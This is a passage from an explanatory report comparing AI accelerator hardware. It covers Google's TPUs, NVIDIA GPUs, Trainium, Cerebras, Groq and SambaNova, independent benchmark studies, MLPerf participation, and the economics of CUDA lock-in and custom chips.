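2. Short floating-point formats that favour range over precision, such as BF16, FP8 and FP4.
3. HBM as the main memory.
4. Custom high-speed links that join many chips into a supercomputer.
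5. On-chip memory that software fills and empties directly, instead of CPU-style caches.
6. Vector units for work other than matrix products.

NVIDIA's GPUs fully match the second, third and fourth, though NVIDIA did not always copy Google. Its P100 GPU of 2016 had HBM and NVIDIA's own chip-to-chip links a year before TPU v2 entered service. A tensor core does the job of the systolic array on a much smaller scale, and the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units do the job of the vector unit. GPUs partly match the fifth, because programmers fill the shared memory in each multiprocessor themselves, but they keep their L2 cache.

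On paper, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs are now nearly matched. Ironwood peaks at 4,614 trillion FP8 operations per second and has 7.3 terabytes per second of HBM bandwidth, while the B200 peaks at about 5,000 trillion and has 8 terabytes per second. Both have two compute dies in a package, and both need roughly 630 operations per byte fetched from HBM to run at peak speed.

TPUs have also become more like GPUs. The arithmetic units in their vector lanes used to be restricted to certain operations, and are now general-purpose. Google has added Pallas, a language for writing kernels by hand, and is making PyTorch, the framework most GPU users know, run directly on TPUs.

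The main difference left is how each chip divides its work. An H100 spreads work over 132 multiprocessors, whose hardware schedules threads as they run, while a TPU has two processors and a compiler that plans the timing in advance. Jouppi and colleagues argue that having a few large processors makes programming simpler. Large units waste capacity when a matrix does not fill them evenly, as happened with the 600 by 600 matrix on the modelled grid. GPUs also handle FP64 and irregular programs, which TPUs are not designed for.

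GPUs and custom chips have therefore converged on matrix products, but much less on other work. Because the tensor cores in GPUs have left custom chips little instruction overhead to save, the custom chips' 25-fold lead of 2017 is unlikely to return.

### Separate chips for training and inference

In April 2026 Google announced two chips for its eighth TPU generation, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* describes the split as new. Google had already built inference chips in between its training chips, but it had not offered both in the same generation. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the specifications.

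| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak (trillion operations/s) | 4,614 (FP8) | 12,600 (FP4) | 10,100 (FP4) |
| HBM (GB) | 192 | 216 | 288 |
| HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | 7,300 | 6,528 | 8,601 |
| On-chip SRAM (MB) | 128 | 128 | 384 |
| Operations per byte to stay busy | 632 | 1,930 | 1,174 |
| Chips per pod | 9,216 | 9,600 | up to 1,024 active |

Training needs arithmetic and links between chips, while decode needs memory. According to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Google's engineers argued at the conference that a chip that did both well would carry circuits that sit idle half the time but still take up area and power.

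The two chips also have different networks. TPU 8t keeps the torus of earlier pods, a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the farthest chip is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops away. This distance hardly matters when chips exchange data mostly with their neighbours, as they do in ordinary training. In a mixture-of-experts model, any chip may need to exchange data with any other to produce the next token, so TPU 8i uses a layout called Boardfly. Four chips form a board, eight fully connected boards form a group, and optical switches link up to 36 groups, so the longest route is seven hops. TPU 8i also replaces the SparseCores with an engine beside the network links that adds up results from different chips without sending them to the compute die or HBM.

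In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Amin Vahdat, who heads Google's AI infrastructure, says that TPU 8t offers nearly three times the compute per pod of Ironwood. This overstates the gain because it compares TPU 8t's speed in FP4 with Ironwood's in FP8. Google says FP4 doubles the matrix unit's throughput, so in FP8 a TPU 8t pod should be about 1.4 times as fast as an Ironwood pod. Each TPU 8t chip also reads its HBM more slowly than an Ironwood chip does.

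He also says that TPU 8i's larger SRAM keeps a model's active working set on the chip. For Llama 3 70B at one byte per number, the chip's 384 MB holds the key-value cache for about 2,300 tokens, which is less than one user with a modest prompt needs. A full pod of 1,024 chips could hold the cache for 2.4 million tokens, so the claim can be true of a pod serving a limited number of users, but not of a single chip.

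Google added two variants in November. Dotson (2026) reports in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* that TPU 8i Max doubles the compute, SRAM and HBM of TPU 8i. It puts two chips in one package, so the ratio of compute to memory stays the same. TPU 8tx is the 8t design with AMD host CPUs and a secure enclave, and Google sells it for confidential inference. Since 8t is a training chip, this suggests that the split between training and inference chips is a matter of emphasis. Vahdat says that 8t and 8i can each run both kinds of work.

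Google claims that TPU 8t delivers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's training performance per dollar, that TPU 8i delivers up to 80 percent more inference per dollar than Ironwood, and that both deliver up to twice its performance per watt. Customers can't check these claims yet. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still marked all four systems "coming soon" after the November announcement. Even for Ironwood, the first inference measurements by outsiders came out only in September, in SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026).

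### Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

Amazon also designs its own training chips, called Trainium, though ServeTheHome describes Google as the only large cloud company that does so. The processors inside Trainium2 and Trainium3 are built around a 128 by 128 systolic array that keeps the weights in place, much as the TPU's does. They can also skip zeros, which is difficult to do with a systolic array. StorageReview's *Google announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* explains that the array is efficient because every cell receives its numbers on a fixed schedule. If the chip drops the zeros, it must either pause the array or add circuits that restore the full stream, which take area and time. TPU v1's designers left out zero-skipping for lack of time but wanted it for later chips.

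Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon said in October 2025 that the cluster it had built for this held nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. Anthropic also uses TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, so Claude's quality can't be credited to any one type of chip. Amazon likewise trained its own Nova models on a mix of Trainium chips and NVIDIA GPUs.

Microsoft's Maia 200, announced in January 2026, is an inference chip. The company rates it at more than 10,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, with 216 GB of HBM and 272 MB of SRAM. Its arithmetic speed is close to TPU 8i's, and its on-chip memory capacity is between those of the two TPUs. Microsoft named OpenAI's GPT-5.2 among the models the chip would serve, but those models were trained on other chips.

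Meta designed its MTIA chips for a different workload. The second version, from 2024, ranks posts and advertisements, which requires reading scattered entries from very large tables. It paired 256 MB of SRAM with the cheap type of memory used in phones instead of HBM, and spread the work over an 8 by 8 grid of small processors. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 language models on more than 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs.

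## Side-by-side measurements of today's accelerators

Google, Amazon and Microsoft build accelerators much as GPU makers do, with matrix units on the chip and HBM beside it. Three smaller American companies, Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, have departed further from that design. Judging by specifications, the SRAM in Cerebras's and Groq's chips suits decode far better than a GPU's HBM does, but timed tests show a much smaller advantage for users.

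### How the three designs work

Chipmakers print dozens of large processors on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across, and then cut it up. Cerebras leaves the wafer almost whole and sells it as one chip. The second version, the WSE-2, has 850,000 small cores, each with 48 KB of SRAM and links to its four neighbours. A single core reads its memory at about 24 gigabytes per second, half the rate of an ordinary DDR5 module, but together the cores reach 20,000 terabytes per second. The compiler gives each layer of a network its own region of the wafer and places regions that exchange data close together. Each core starts work when its inputs arrive, an arrangement called dataflow, so the wafer needs no central scheduler.

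A Groq chip has 230 MB of SRAM and no other memory. On a GPU, the time a read takes depends on whether the data are in a cache and on what else is using the memory, so the hardware has to schedule threads as they run. Groq removed the caches and most of the control circuits, and every operation takes a known number of clock cycles, so the compiler can schedule the whole program in advance. If a weight takes five cycles to reach a multiplier, the compiler schedules the read for cycle 0 and the multiplication for cycle 5. However, changing the model can require a new schedule.

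SambaNova's chip is a grid of compute units and memory units joined by switches, with 640 of each in the SN30 version. Before a run, the compiler sets the switches so that results flow from one unit to the next. For attention, one group of units can score queries against keys and pass the scores to a second group that computes softmax. The second group passes its fractions to a third, which averages the values. Like merged GPU kernels, this avoids writing the intermediate results to memory. If a model is too big for the grid, the compiler cuts it into sections, which load in turn from memory outside the chip.

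### Eight platforms and a small language model

In April 2026 Golden and colleagues, at Harvard and Meta, published measurements from eight platforms. Their access to the machines was uneven:

| Platform | What the team used |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 and H100, AMD MI300X | Servers with eight GPUs |
| Google TPUv5e | Chips rented from Google |
| Intel Gaudi | First-generation chips rented from Amazon |
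| Cerebras CS-3 | One wafer, and the online service for larger models |
| Groq | One rack of 72 chips, and the online service for Llama 3.1 |
| SambaNova SN40 | The online service only, with the older SN30 standing in for power and small tests |

The main speed test ran Llama 3.1 8B with few requests at a time. The table's last column compares rated memory bandwidth per chip, calculated from the study's specifications.

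| Accelerator | Time per token (H100 = 100) | Speed (H100 = 1) | Bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS-3 | 23 | 4.4 | 6,300 |
| Groq | 30 | 3.3 | 24 |
| SambaNova SN40 | 49 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

All three beat the H100, but by amounts that have little to do with their bandwidth. In a 16-bit format the model's weights fill 16 GB, which an H100 needs at least 4.8 milliseconds to read. Cerebras's time per token must therefore have been at least 1.1 milliseconds, yet the wafer could read the same weights in under a microsecond. This is partly because a token passes through the model's 32 layers in order, so with a single request most of the wafer sits idle while one region computes. That explains at most a factor of 32 in a shortfall of about 1,400. Moving data between cores and running the steps that use no weights probably take up most of the remaining time.

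SambaNova's result has the opposite problem, because its chip was twice as fast as the H100 despite having less memory bandwidth. Its online service probably spread the model over several chips. A customer can't see how many chips handle a request, so the two online results measure the speed of a service and are weak evidence of speed per chip or per dollar.

Software also affects the gap. When Golden and colleagues switched off the H100's best optimisations, its time per token rose by up to 2.14 times, about as large as SambaNova's whole lead. They still attribute most of the differences to hardware, because they tested 13 versions of Groq's software over six months and found no significant change in speed. This is weak evidence, since the software could have been poorly optimised throughout.

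In the study's models of each machine, the ranking changes with the workload. A chip counts as optimal here if no other chip is better on both response time and energy per token. For Llama 3.1 70B with contexts of 128,000 tokens, Cerebras is optimal at small batch sizes, and SambaNova, the MI300X, the H100 and the TPU replace it at larger ones. With the 405-billion-weight version of Llama, the H100 and MI300X are optimal alongside Cerebras even for a single request. Groq is no longer optimal once a large model needs hundreds of chips, because of the time they spend exchanging data. None of this has been checked at scale on the machines themselves, since the team's Cerebras and Groq systems could not run different batch sizes.

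### Power when idle

Golden and colleagues also recorded each machine's idle power as a share of its rated power. The energy a machine uses while idle has to be counted toward the tokens it produces when busy. The last two columns show the calculated effect, assuming that a busy machine draws its full rated power.

| Platform | Idle power (share of rating) | Energy per token if busy half the time (always busy = 1) | Energy per token if busy a tenth of the time |
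|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA and AMD GPUs | 20% | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Gaudi | 30% | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| SambaNova | 40% | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Cerebras | 80% | 1.8 | 8.2 |

Cerebras's machine also draws as much power in decode as in prefill, while the H100 drops to between 50 and 60 percent of its rated power in decode. According to the study, a wafer that is busy less than 34 percent of the time uses more energy per token than a cluster of 32 H100s. A popular online service can keep its machines busier than that, but a laboratory or hospital that buys its own might not.

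These readings don't all cover the same equipment. The GPU figures come from sensors on the chips. For Cerebras and SambaNova, the team had to read the units that distribute power to the whole system, including its fans, pumps and power supplies. A complete GPU server would probably idle at a higher share of its rating than its GPUs do, so the real gap may be smaller than 80 percent versus 20 percent, though it is unlikely to disappear.

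### An energy formula that divides by time

The study's most dramatic numbers are for the energy used to move data. Golden and colleagues report that sending a byte 161 millimetres across a Cerebras wafer takes 34,454 times less energy than sending it between H100s, and 2.74 times less than sending it between Groq chips. Their printed formula for energy subtracts idle power from measured power and then divides by time, when it should multiply. An extra 100 watts for two seconds is 200 joules, but the printed formula gives 50, so a slower transfer would appear to use less energy.

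The ratio is hard to believe, though it may be a printing error in an otherwise correct calculation. As a rule of thumb, moving one bit a millimetre across a chip takes about 0.1 picojoules, so moving a byte 161 millimetres would take around 130 picojoules. If the H100 needed 34,454 times as much, it would use 4.4 microjoules per byte. Its links can send 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, and at that rate the transfer would draw 2 megawatts, while the chip is rated at 700 watts. The ratio could only be right for very small messages, where almost all the energy goes into starting the transfer.

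The CS-3 measurements have a problem too. By the study's own ratios, a CS-3 is rated at about 24 kilowatts and draws most of that when idle. Whole-system power meters are therefore poorly suited to detecting the energy one core uses to send data to another. It is reasonable to accept, based on physics, that short wires on a wafer use less energy than links between chips, but to ignore the size of the reported ratio.

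### Getting a model to run

Golden and colleagues say their biggest difficulty was getting models to run effectively. Groq had advertised support for Llama, but deploying one Llama model on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half of coordination, with repeated compiler problems. In the end, the team could run only the versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand, not variants of them.

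PyTorch has more than 3,000 operations, but SambaNova's and Groq's software each supported a few hundred. Groq's lacked PyTorch's standard attention operation, so the steps of attention had to run separately. Cerebras uses its own version of PyTorch, and its more than 30 ready-made models are mainly for training. Building a model for Groq could take 75 minutes, and the time grew in proportion to the number of chips. That hardly matters to a company that serves one fixed model for months, but it would be unworkable for a researcher who changes the model ten times a day.

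Groq's chips were often very fast on the operations they could run, multiplying matrices up to 14 times as fast as an H100 and computing reciprocal square roots 300 times as fast. The tests used small inputs, for which a GPU probably spends much of its time launching the kernel. Groq's chips also drew up to 18.6 times as much power as other platforms on matrix multiplication. If both figures come from comparable runs, the chips saved time but not energy.

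### MLPerf and who stays away

A standard test with agreed rules would remove many of these difficulties, and the closest thing to one is MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Its training test measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy, which stops a maker from gaining speed by rounding numbers until accuracy suffers. In June, AMD (2026) entered both language-model training tests with an MXFP4 recipe and moved from single servers to several working together.

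In the MLPerf Training round published on 16 November 2026, NVIDIA was the only company with results on every test. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026), NVIDIA's own account, reports that Rubin GPUs trained up to twice as fast as GB300s. Going from 256 to 1,024 Rubin GPUs cut the time for the DeepSeek-V3 test from 16 minutes to about four. The 256-GPU run used about 68 GPU-hours, while DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million, on older chips, for training the real model. The test covers a tiny part of a full run and can't show how well a cluster runs through months of failures. *MLPerf Training v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reports that Google kept pace in the same round.

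MLPerf results are hard to turn into a ranking of chips, because each company chooses its own tests and the size of its system. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) makes this complaint about April's inference round, and September's round had the same weakness. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), AMD came first on the DeepSeek-R1 test with 512 of its MI355X GPUs, 1.8 times as many as the 288 in each of NVIDIA's GB300 and GB200 entries.

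The companies with the most unusual designs are missing from the MLPerf results. MLCommons lists 24 organisations in June's training round, most of them server makers and cloud companies, and Cerebras, Groq, SambaNova and Amazon are not among them. April's inference round also had 24 participants, a record according to *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (Kanter, 2026), but every accelerator came from AMD, NVIDIA or Intel. Google did not enter its Ironwood TPU (taekim, *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*), and had last entered a TPU for inference in April 2025. Without these entries, buyers have only the makers' own figures, but absence doesn't prove that a chip is slow, since entries take months of engineering and a small company may have better uses for its staff.

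A newer test, MLPerf Endpoints, might close part of this gap. It measures a model through its online interface, which is how Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova sell much of their service. Makers can submit results at any time, because two rounds a year are too slow when important models appear every few weeks (MLCommons, 2026). The first demonstration, in March 2026, had entries from AMD, Intel, Google, NVIDIA and the benchmarking company Krai.

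NVIDIA's main claim from Endpoints is that Rubin delivers more than ten times the throughput per watt of the GB300 on Kimi K3, a large open model. The result is provisional because MLCommons has not yet verified the Rubin run. The figures below are from Koparkar's footnote, except for the last two rows, which are calculated from those figures.

| | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 |
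| Requests at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second, all users | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Tokens per second per user | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Wait for the first token (90 percent of requests) | 2.3 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Power (kilowatts) | 60 | 100.9 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 37 | 410 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 46 | 1,294 |

Per GPU, Rubin was 28 times as fast here, but only about twice as fast in the training tests and in September's inference round. Much of the difference comes from the rule that each user must get at least 50 tokens per second. At that speed, the GB300 system handled one request per GPU at a time, so it got almost no benefit from batching, while Rubin handled 32. Google's first TPU benefited similarly from a time limit that the K80 GPU could barely meet. At a lower minimum speed, the GB300 could batch more requests and Rubin's lead would probably shrink. NVIDIA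 also says the comparison was at the same response speed, although Rubin's users waited twice as long for the first token.

### Training on dataflow chips

*DABench-LLM* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed outside tests of training on chips from companies that skip MLPerf. The team used machines at Argonne National Laboratory and the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center to test Cerebras's WSE-2, SambaNova's SN30 and a chip from Graphcore, a British company whose processors have 1,472 small cores, each with its own memory. All three chips are older generations. Many of the measurements are estimates from the makers' compilers, and the team declined to rank the companies because a fair comparison was too difficult.

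| Chip | Best share of peak speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras WSE-2 | about 20% | On-chip memory, which ran out between 72 and 78 layers |
| SambaNova SN30 | 18% | Outside memory, at 0.2 terabytes per second |
| Graphcore Bow | 41% | On-chip memory, which ran out at 10 layers |

The WSE-2 had enough memory bandwidth to put every test well inside the flat part of the roofline, where bandwidth doesn't limit performance, and the compiler assigned up to 93 percent of the cores to work. The wafer still reached only a fifth of its peak performance. Hu and colleagues think the kernels need improvement.

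The largest model that fitted had about 500 million weights, which is very small for a language model today. Its weights would take up only 1 GB in a 16-bit format, but the model filled the wafer's 40 GB of memory because training also stores activations, gradients and optimiser state, and on this chip the program takes up memory too. Beyond 36 layers, the data that configure the cores grew so quickly that speed fell steeply.

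SambaNova's chip can train much larger models because it loads them in sections, but the sections never used more than 60 percent of the chip on average. Training a 7-billion-weight Llama model was slower on four chips in two machines (945 tokens per second) than on two chips in one machine (1,540), because the link between machines was much slower than the link within one.

### Why SRAM machines run short of room

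An SRAM cell normally uses six transistors to store a bit, while the DRAM in an HBM stack uses one transistor and a capacitor. SRAM also has to share the processor's silicon with the arithmetic circuits. Cerebras uses almost an entire wafer for its chip and fits 44 GB of SRAM on it, less than the 80 GB of HBM beside a single H100. The current wafer has only 4 GB more than the WSE-2 because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking.

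Key-value caches make the shortage worse. Llama 3 70B, stored at one byte per weight, needs two wafers, which leaves 18 GB free. One user with a context of 131,072 tokens needs a 21.5 GB cache, which doesn't fit. A third wafer would make room for two such users. The weights need 305 Groq chips, and each such user needs more than 90 additional chips. A single TPU 8i, with 288 GB of HBM, could hold the weights and caches for ten such users, though it would produce each token more slowly.

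Contexts are getting longer. In August, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, released a benchmark of coding agents with contexts of up to a million tokens. At that length, a single user's cache for Llama 3 70B would take 164 GB, the memory of nearly four wafers. The systems named in the benchmark include NVIDIA's GB300 and B200 and AMD's MI355X, all three of which use HBM.

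Makers have responded by adding memory outside the chip. Cerebras can keep the weights in external memory and stream them onto the wafer one layer at a time, while the activations stay in SRAM. In Hu and colleagues' tests, this reduced the training speed of a small GPT-2 model by only 20 percent. Streaming suits training because each weight is used for a whole batch of examples, but in decode for a single user, the link to external memory would become the bottleneck that SRAM was meant to remove. For large models, Cerebras instead spreads the layers over several wafers. SambaNova's SN40 has 64 GB of memory at 2 terabytes per second, so it has a GPU's capacity but also its bandwidth limit.

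### NVIDIA and Groq

The other solution is to run the same model on both kinds of chip. In December 2025, NVIDIA took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's inference technology and hired some of its staff, including its president and its founder, Jonathan Ross. Press reports put the price at about $20 billion. Groq remained a separate company under a new chief executive and kept its cloud service.

In March 2026, NVIDIA announced the Groq 3, a chip with 500 MB of SRAM and 150 terabytes per second of bandwidth, about twice as much of each as the chip Golden and colleagues tested. A rack of 256 chips has 128 GB of SRAM and works beside racks of Rubin GPUs. The GPUs do the prefill and, during decode, the attention steps, so the key-value caches stay in HBM. The Groq chips do the feed-forward steps, which need only the weights.

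The roofline shows why this division makes sense. About 80 percent of Llama 3 70B's weights are in the feed-forward layers. If Groq chips held them, an H100 decoding for one user with a 4,096-token context would read about 14 GB per token instead of 71 GB, and its ceiling would rise from 47 tokens per second to about 240. A Rubin GPU has more bandwidth, so both ceilings would be higher, but the ratio between them would be the same.

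That calculation assumes that passing data between the two kinds of chip takes no time. The model has 80 layers, and each needs one trip to the Groq chips and one back, or 160 trips per token. At 1,000 tokens per second, each trip would have to take less than 6 microseconds, even if the arithmetic were instantaneous. Memory capacity is also a constraint, since a model with a trillion one-byte weights would need about eight racks of Groq chips.

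When NVIDIA announced the system, it projected up to 35 times as much throughput per megawatt on trillion-weight models. The company's November entry in MLPerf Endpoints, the one with the tenfold gain, lists 32 Rubin GPUs and no Groq chips.

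## Evidence from software, prices and sales

Google's Ironwood TPU and NVIDIA's B200 GPU have nearly the same specified peak speed and memory bandwidth. Yet NVIDIA sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the three months to 25 October 2026, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to make the products, was 74.8 percent. Competition from similar chips has not pushed its prices close to its production costs. The usual explanations are software and scale, though a chip shortage would have much the same effect on sales and margins.

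### From a line of PyTorch to the chip

Researchers write most neural networks in PyTorch, and a line of it that multiplies two matrices doesn't mention CUDA, NVIDIA or any chip. Several layers of software turn it into work for one:

| Layer | Job | NVIDIA | AMD | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes the network | PyTorch | PyTorch | JAX, PyTorch |
| Compiler | Merges steps and generates code | CUDA compiler, Triton | ROCm compiler, Triton | XLA |
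| Tuned kernels | Do the standard operations fast | cuBLAS, cuDNN | rocBLAS, MIOpen | XLA, Pallas |
| Communication | Moves data between chips | NCCL | RCCL | XLA |
| Driver | Loads kernels and manages memory | CUDA driver | ROCm driver | TPU runtime |

PyTorch first checks where the matrices are stored. If they are on an NVIDIA GPU, it calls cuBLAS, which has many kernels for matrix multiplication and picks one to suit the matrices' shapes and number format. The driver then puts that kernel in the GPU's queue. A programmer can also have PyTorch capture a whole layer at once so that a compiler can merge steps, for example by applying the nonlinear function to each output tile before it goes back to HBM.

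The maker of a new chip has to supply all the software below the framework, and a single gap can make the chip much slower. Suppose a chip multiplies as fast as an H100 but has no kernel for one unusual step. The host CPU must do that step, so a 34 MB matrix must be sent there and back over a link that carries 64 gigabytes per second. The round trip takes about 1.05 milliseconds, while the 4,096 by 4,096 product that made the matrix takes 0.14 milliseconds at peak speed. The missing kernel makes the chip more than seven times slower, even before counting the CPU's work. Groq's and SambaNova's software had many such gaps.

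Poorly tuned kernels also slow a chip considerably. Software updates alone more than doubled the H100's MLPerf speed, so a rival chip with identical hardware and first-release software could easily be two or three times slower.

### What it costs to leave CUDA

CUDA locks customers in mostly through the kernels they have written themselves. A CUDA kernel assumes warps of 32 threads, a certain amount of shared memory and NVIDIA's tensor-core instructions. AMD offers a tool that translates CUDA source into its own, very similar language, and the result often runs. But AMD's data-centre GPUs group threads in 64s and have different caches, so someone has to retune the kernel. A customer whose code uses only standard PyTorch operations has much less to rewrite.

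Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, argued that computing was splitting up among specialised chips. According to The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending*, they assumed that moving software to a specialised processor costs $11 per line of code.

At that price, a company with a million lines of its own GPU code would pay $11 million to leave. Suppose that a GPU costs $30,000 and that a rival chip doing the same work costs $18,000. The company would then save $12,000 per chip and break even at 917 chips. With 100 chips it would save only $1.2 million, much less than the cost of the rewrite. With 100,000 it would save $1.2 billion, and the rewrite would cost less than 1 percent of that. CUDA therefore protects NVIDIA's sales to universities and small companies well, but protects its sales to the largest customers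 rather badly. Thompson and Spanuth add that programs, once rewritten, tend not to move back, so a rival that pays for a customer's first rewrite gains some lock-in of its own.

### When a custom chip pays

A company that designs its own chip faces the same calculation with a bigger fixed cost. The chip pays if

saving per chip × number of chips > cost of design and software.

If the design costs $400 million and the software takes 10 million lines, which cost $110 million at the same rate, the total is $510 million. At a saving of $12,000 per chip, the company needs 42,500 chips to break even.

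A delay can erase this saving. If the cost of doing the same work on GPUs falls 25 percent each year, a chip that arrives one year late competes with a price of $22,500, and the saving shrinks to $4,500.

| Chips needed | Net gain if on time | Net gain if one year late |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −$390 million | −$465 million |
| 100,000 | $690 million | −$60 million |
| 1,000,000 | $11.5 billion | $4.0 billion |

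If the GPU's price falls by the assumed 25 percent a year, it costs $16,875 after a two-year delay. That is less than the custom chip, so no volume is large enough for the custom chip to break even. The assumed rate is not extreme, since Epoch AI's price data for 2023 to 2025 imply a fall of about 33 percent a year.

Thompson and Spanuth's model also depends heavily on how fast general chips improve. For an application with a market of about 83,000 processors, they found that a specialized chip had to be 100 times faster to be worthwhile in 2000 to 2004, but only twice as fast in 2008 to 2013. A simplified calculation shows why the requirement fell so far. If a specialized chip starts out s times as fast as general chips, and general chips improve by a fraction g each year, its lead lasts ln(s)/ln(1 + g) years. When general chips improve by 50 percent a year, a twofold lead lasts 1.7 years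 and a hundredfold lead lasts 11. At 10 percent a year, a twofold lead lasts more than seven years.

The published version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* counts GPUs as specialised chips because they do fewer things than CPUs but do them better. By that definition, the GPU's success over the CPU bears out the paper's thesis. It is less clear whether custom chips will in turn overtake GPUs. CPUs had nearly stopped improving when GPUs overtook them, but AI chips have lately gained about 50% in performance per dollar each year, roughly the rate that made specialisation so unattractive around 2000. A custom chip can stay competitive at that rate only if its maker keeps redesigning it, as Google does, and spends the $400 million again for each generation.

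### The price of a GPU

A saving of $12,000 would come mostly from NVIDIA's margin. At a margin of 74.8 percent, a GPU that sells for $30,000 costs about $7,560 to make. If a company can get a custom chip made at the same cost, that chip can be the better purchase even if it does only half as much work, because two of them would cost $15,120 and do the work of one $30,000 GPU.

Google's outside sales may soon test this. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* (2026) quotes a Morgan Stanley analyst who expects Google to sell TPU systems at a gross margin of 30 percent. At that margin, a chip that costs $7,560 to make would sell for $10,800, about a third of NVIDIA's price. These figures are an analyst's assumptions, not Google's accounts. Amazon similarly says it expects its own use of Trainium to save "tens of billions"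 of dollars in capital spending per year, and to make inference several percentage points more profitable than it would be on other companies' chips.

NVIDIA's scale, however, gives it an advantage. Its operating expenses, which include research and software development, were $9.2 billion in the quarter, or 8 percent of its revenue. A competitor with a tenth of the revenue would have to spend 79 percent of it to match that. This advantage seems more durable than the CUDA language itself, because NVIDIA's revenue pays for each new round of kernels as well as each new chip.

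### What the companies sell

NVIDIA's revenue for the quarter was $115.8 billion, up 103 percent from a year earlier, and 93 percent of it came from data centres. The other companies report their chip businesses in ways that make comparison difficult.

Amazon says its chip business has passed $25 billion a year, which is 6 percent of NVIDIA's data-centre sales at their current rate. That figure includes Graviton, a CPU, and Nitro, a network card, as well as Trainium, and counts only what customers pay to rent them. When the rate was $20 billion, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said it would have been about $50 billion if Amazon sold its chips outright, as NVIDIA does. Amazon didn't give a separate figure for Trainium in these announcements.

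Alphabet, Google's parent, gives no separate TPU revenue either. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, called TPU systems a meaningful contributor to the growth of a $30.7 billion quarter and claimed more than 100 significant TPU customers. Google used to offer TPUs only in its own cloud, but it now also installs them in customers' data centres and has agreements to supply them through Oracle and Crux AI. Morgan Stanley forecasts $84 billion of TPU-related revenue in 2027. NVIDIA has forecast 75 percent growth next year on sales of up to $428 billion this year, which would bring them to about $750 billion.

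AMD is NVIDIA's main rival among GPU sellers. *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (Martin, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle as customers for AMD's MI455X. AMD's data-centre revenue, which includes server CPUs, rose 97 percent in the third quarter, compared with 110 percent for NVIDIA's far larger data-centre business.

NVIDIA's own figures also contain a hint about lock-in. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, splits data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. The second group grew 195 percent, while the totals imply that hyperscalers' purchases grew about 71 percent. Spending on NVIDIA's chips is therefore growing more slowly among the customers who can afford their own, as the break-even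 calculation predicts. This is not proof, because hyperscalers also rent capacity from the smaller clouds, and 71 percent growth does not suggest that they are abandoning NVIDIA.

### Revenue is not computation

If one company buys an NVIDIA GPU for $30,000 and another makes an equally fast chip for its own use at a cost of $10,800, NVIDIA accounts for 74 percent of the spending and half of the computing power. It has 100 percent of the revenue, however, because the second company sold nothing. For years, Google likewise made TPUs for its own use and did not sell them.

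Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's installed AI computing power at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, a unit that adds up the peak speeds of different chips. By Epoch AI's figures, NVIDIA chips made up a little over 60 percent of the total in early 2026, and Google and Amazon chips made up most of the rest. Epoch AI also estimates that at the end of 2025 Google, the company that relied least on GPUs, was the largest single owner of AI computing power, ahead of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, because of its TPUs.

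Ownership is also concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together holding 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If Google had the most of the five, it held at least 14 percent of the world's total. Companies of this size can pay for custom chips many times over, so most of the world's AI computing power belongs to the owners least tied to NVIDIA by CUDA.

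All of these numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates NVIDIA and AMD chip counts from revenue, so an error in the assumed price becomes an error in the count, and it infers TPU volumes from less direct evidence. The estimates cover chips delivered, some of which do not yet have a data centre to run in (Epoch AI). Peak speed also does not reflect how well the software uses the chip, which accounts for much of the difference between makers.

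### Cheaper ways to port software

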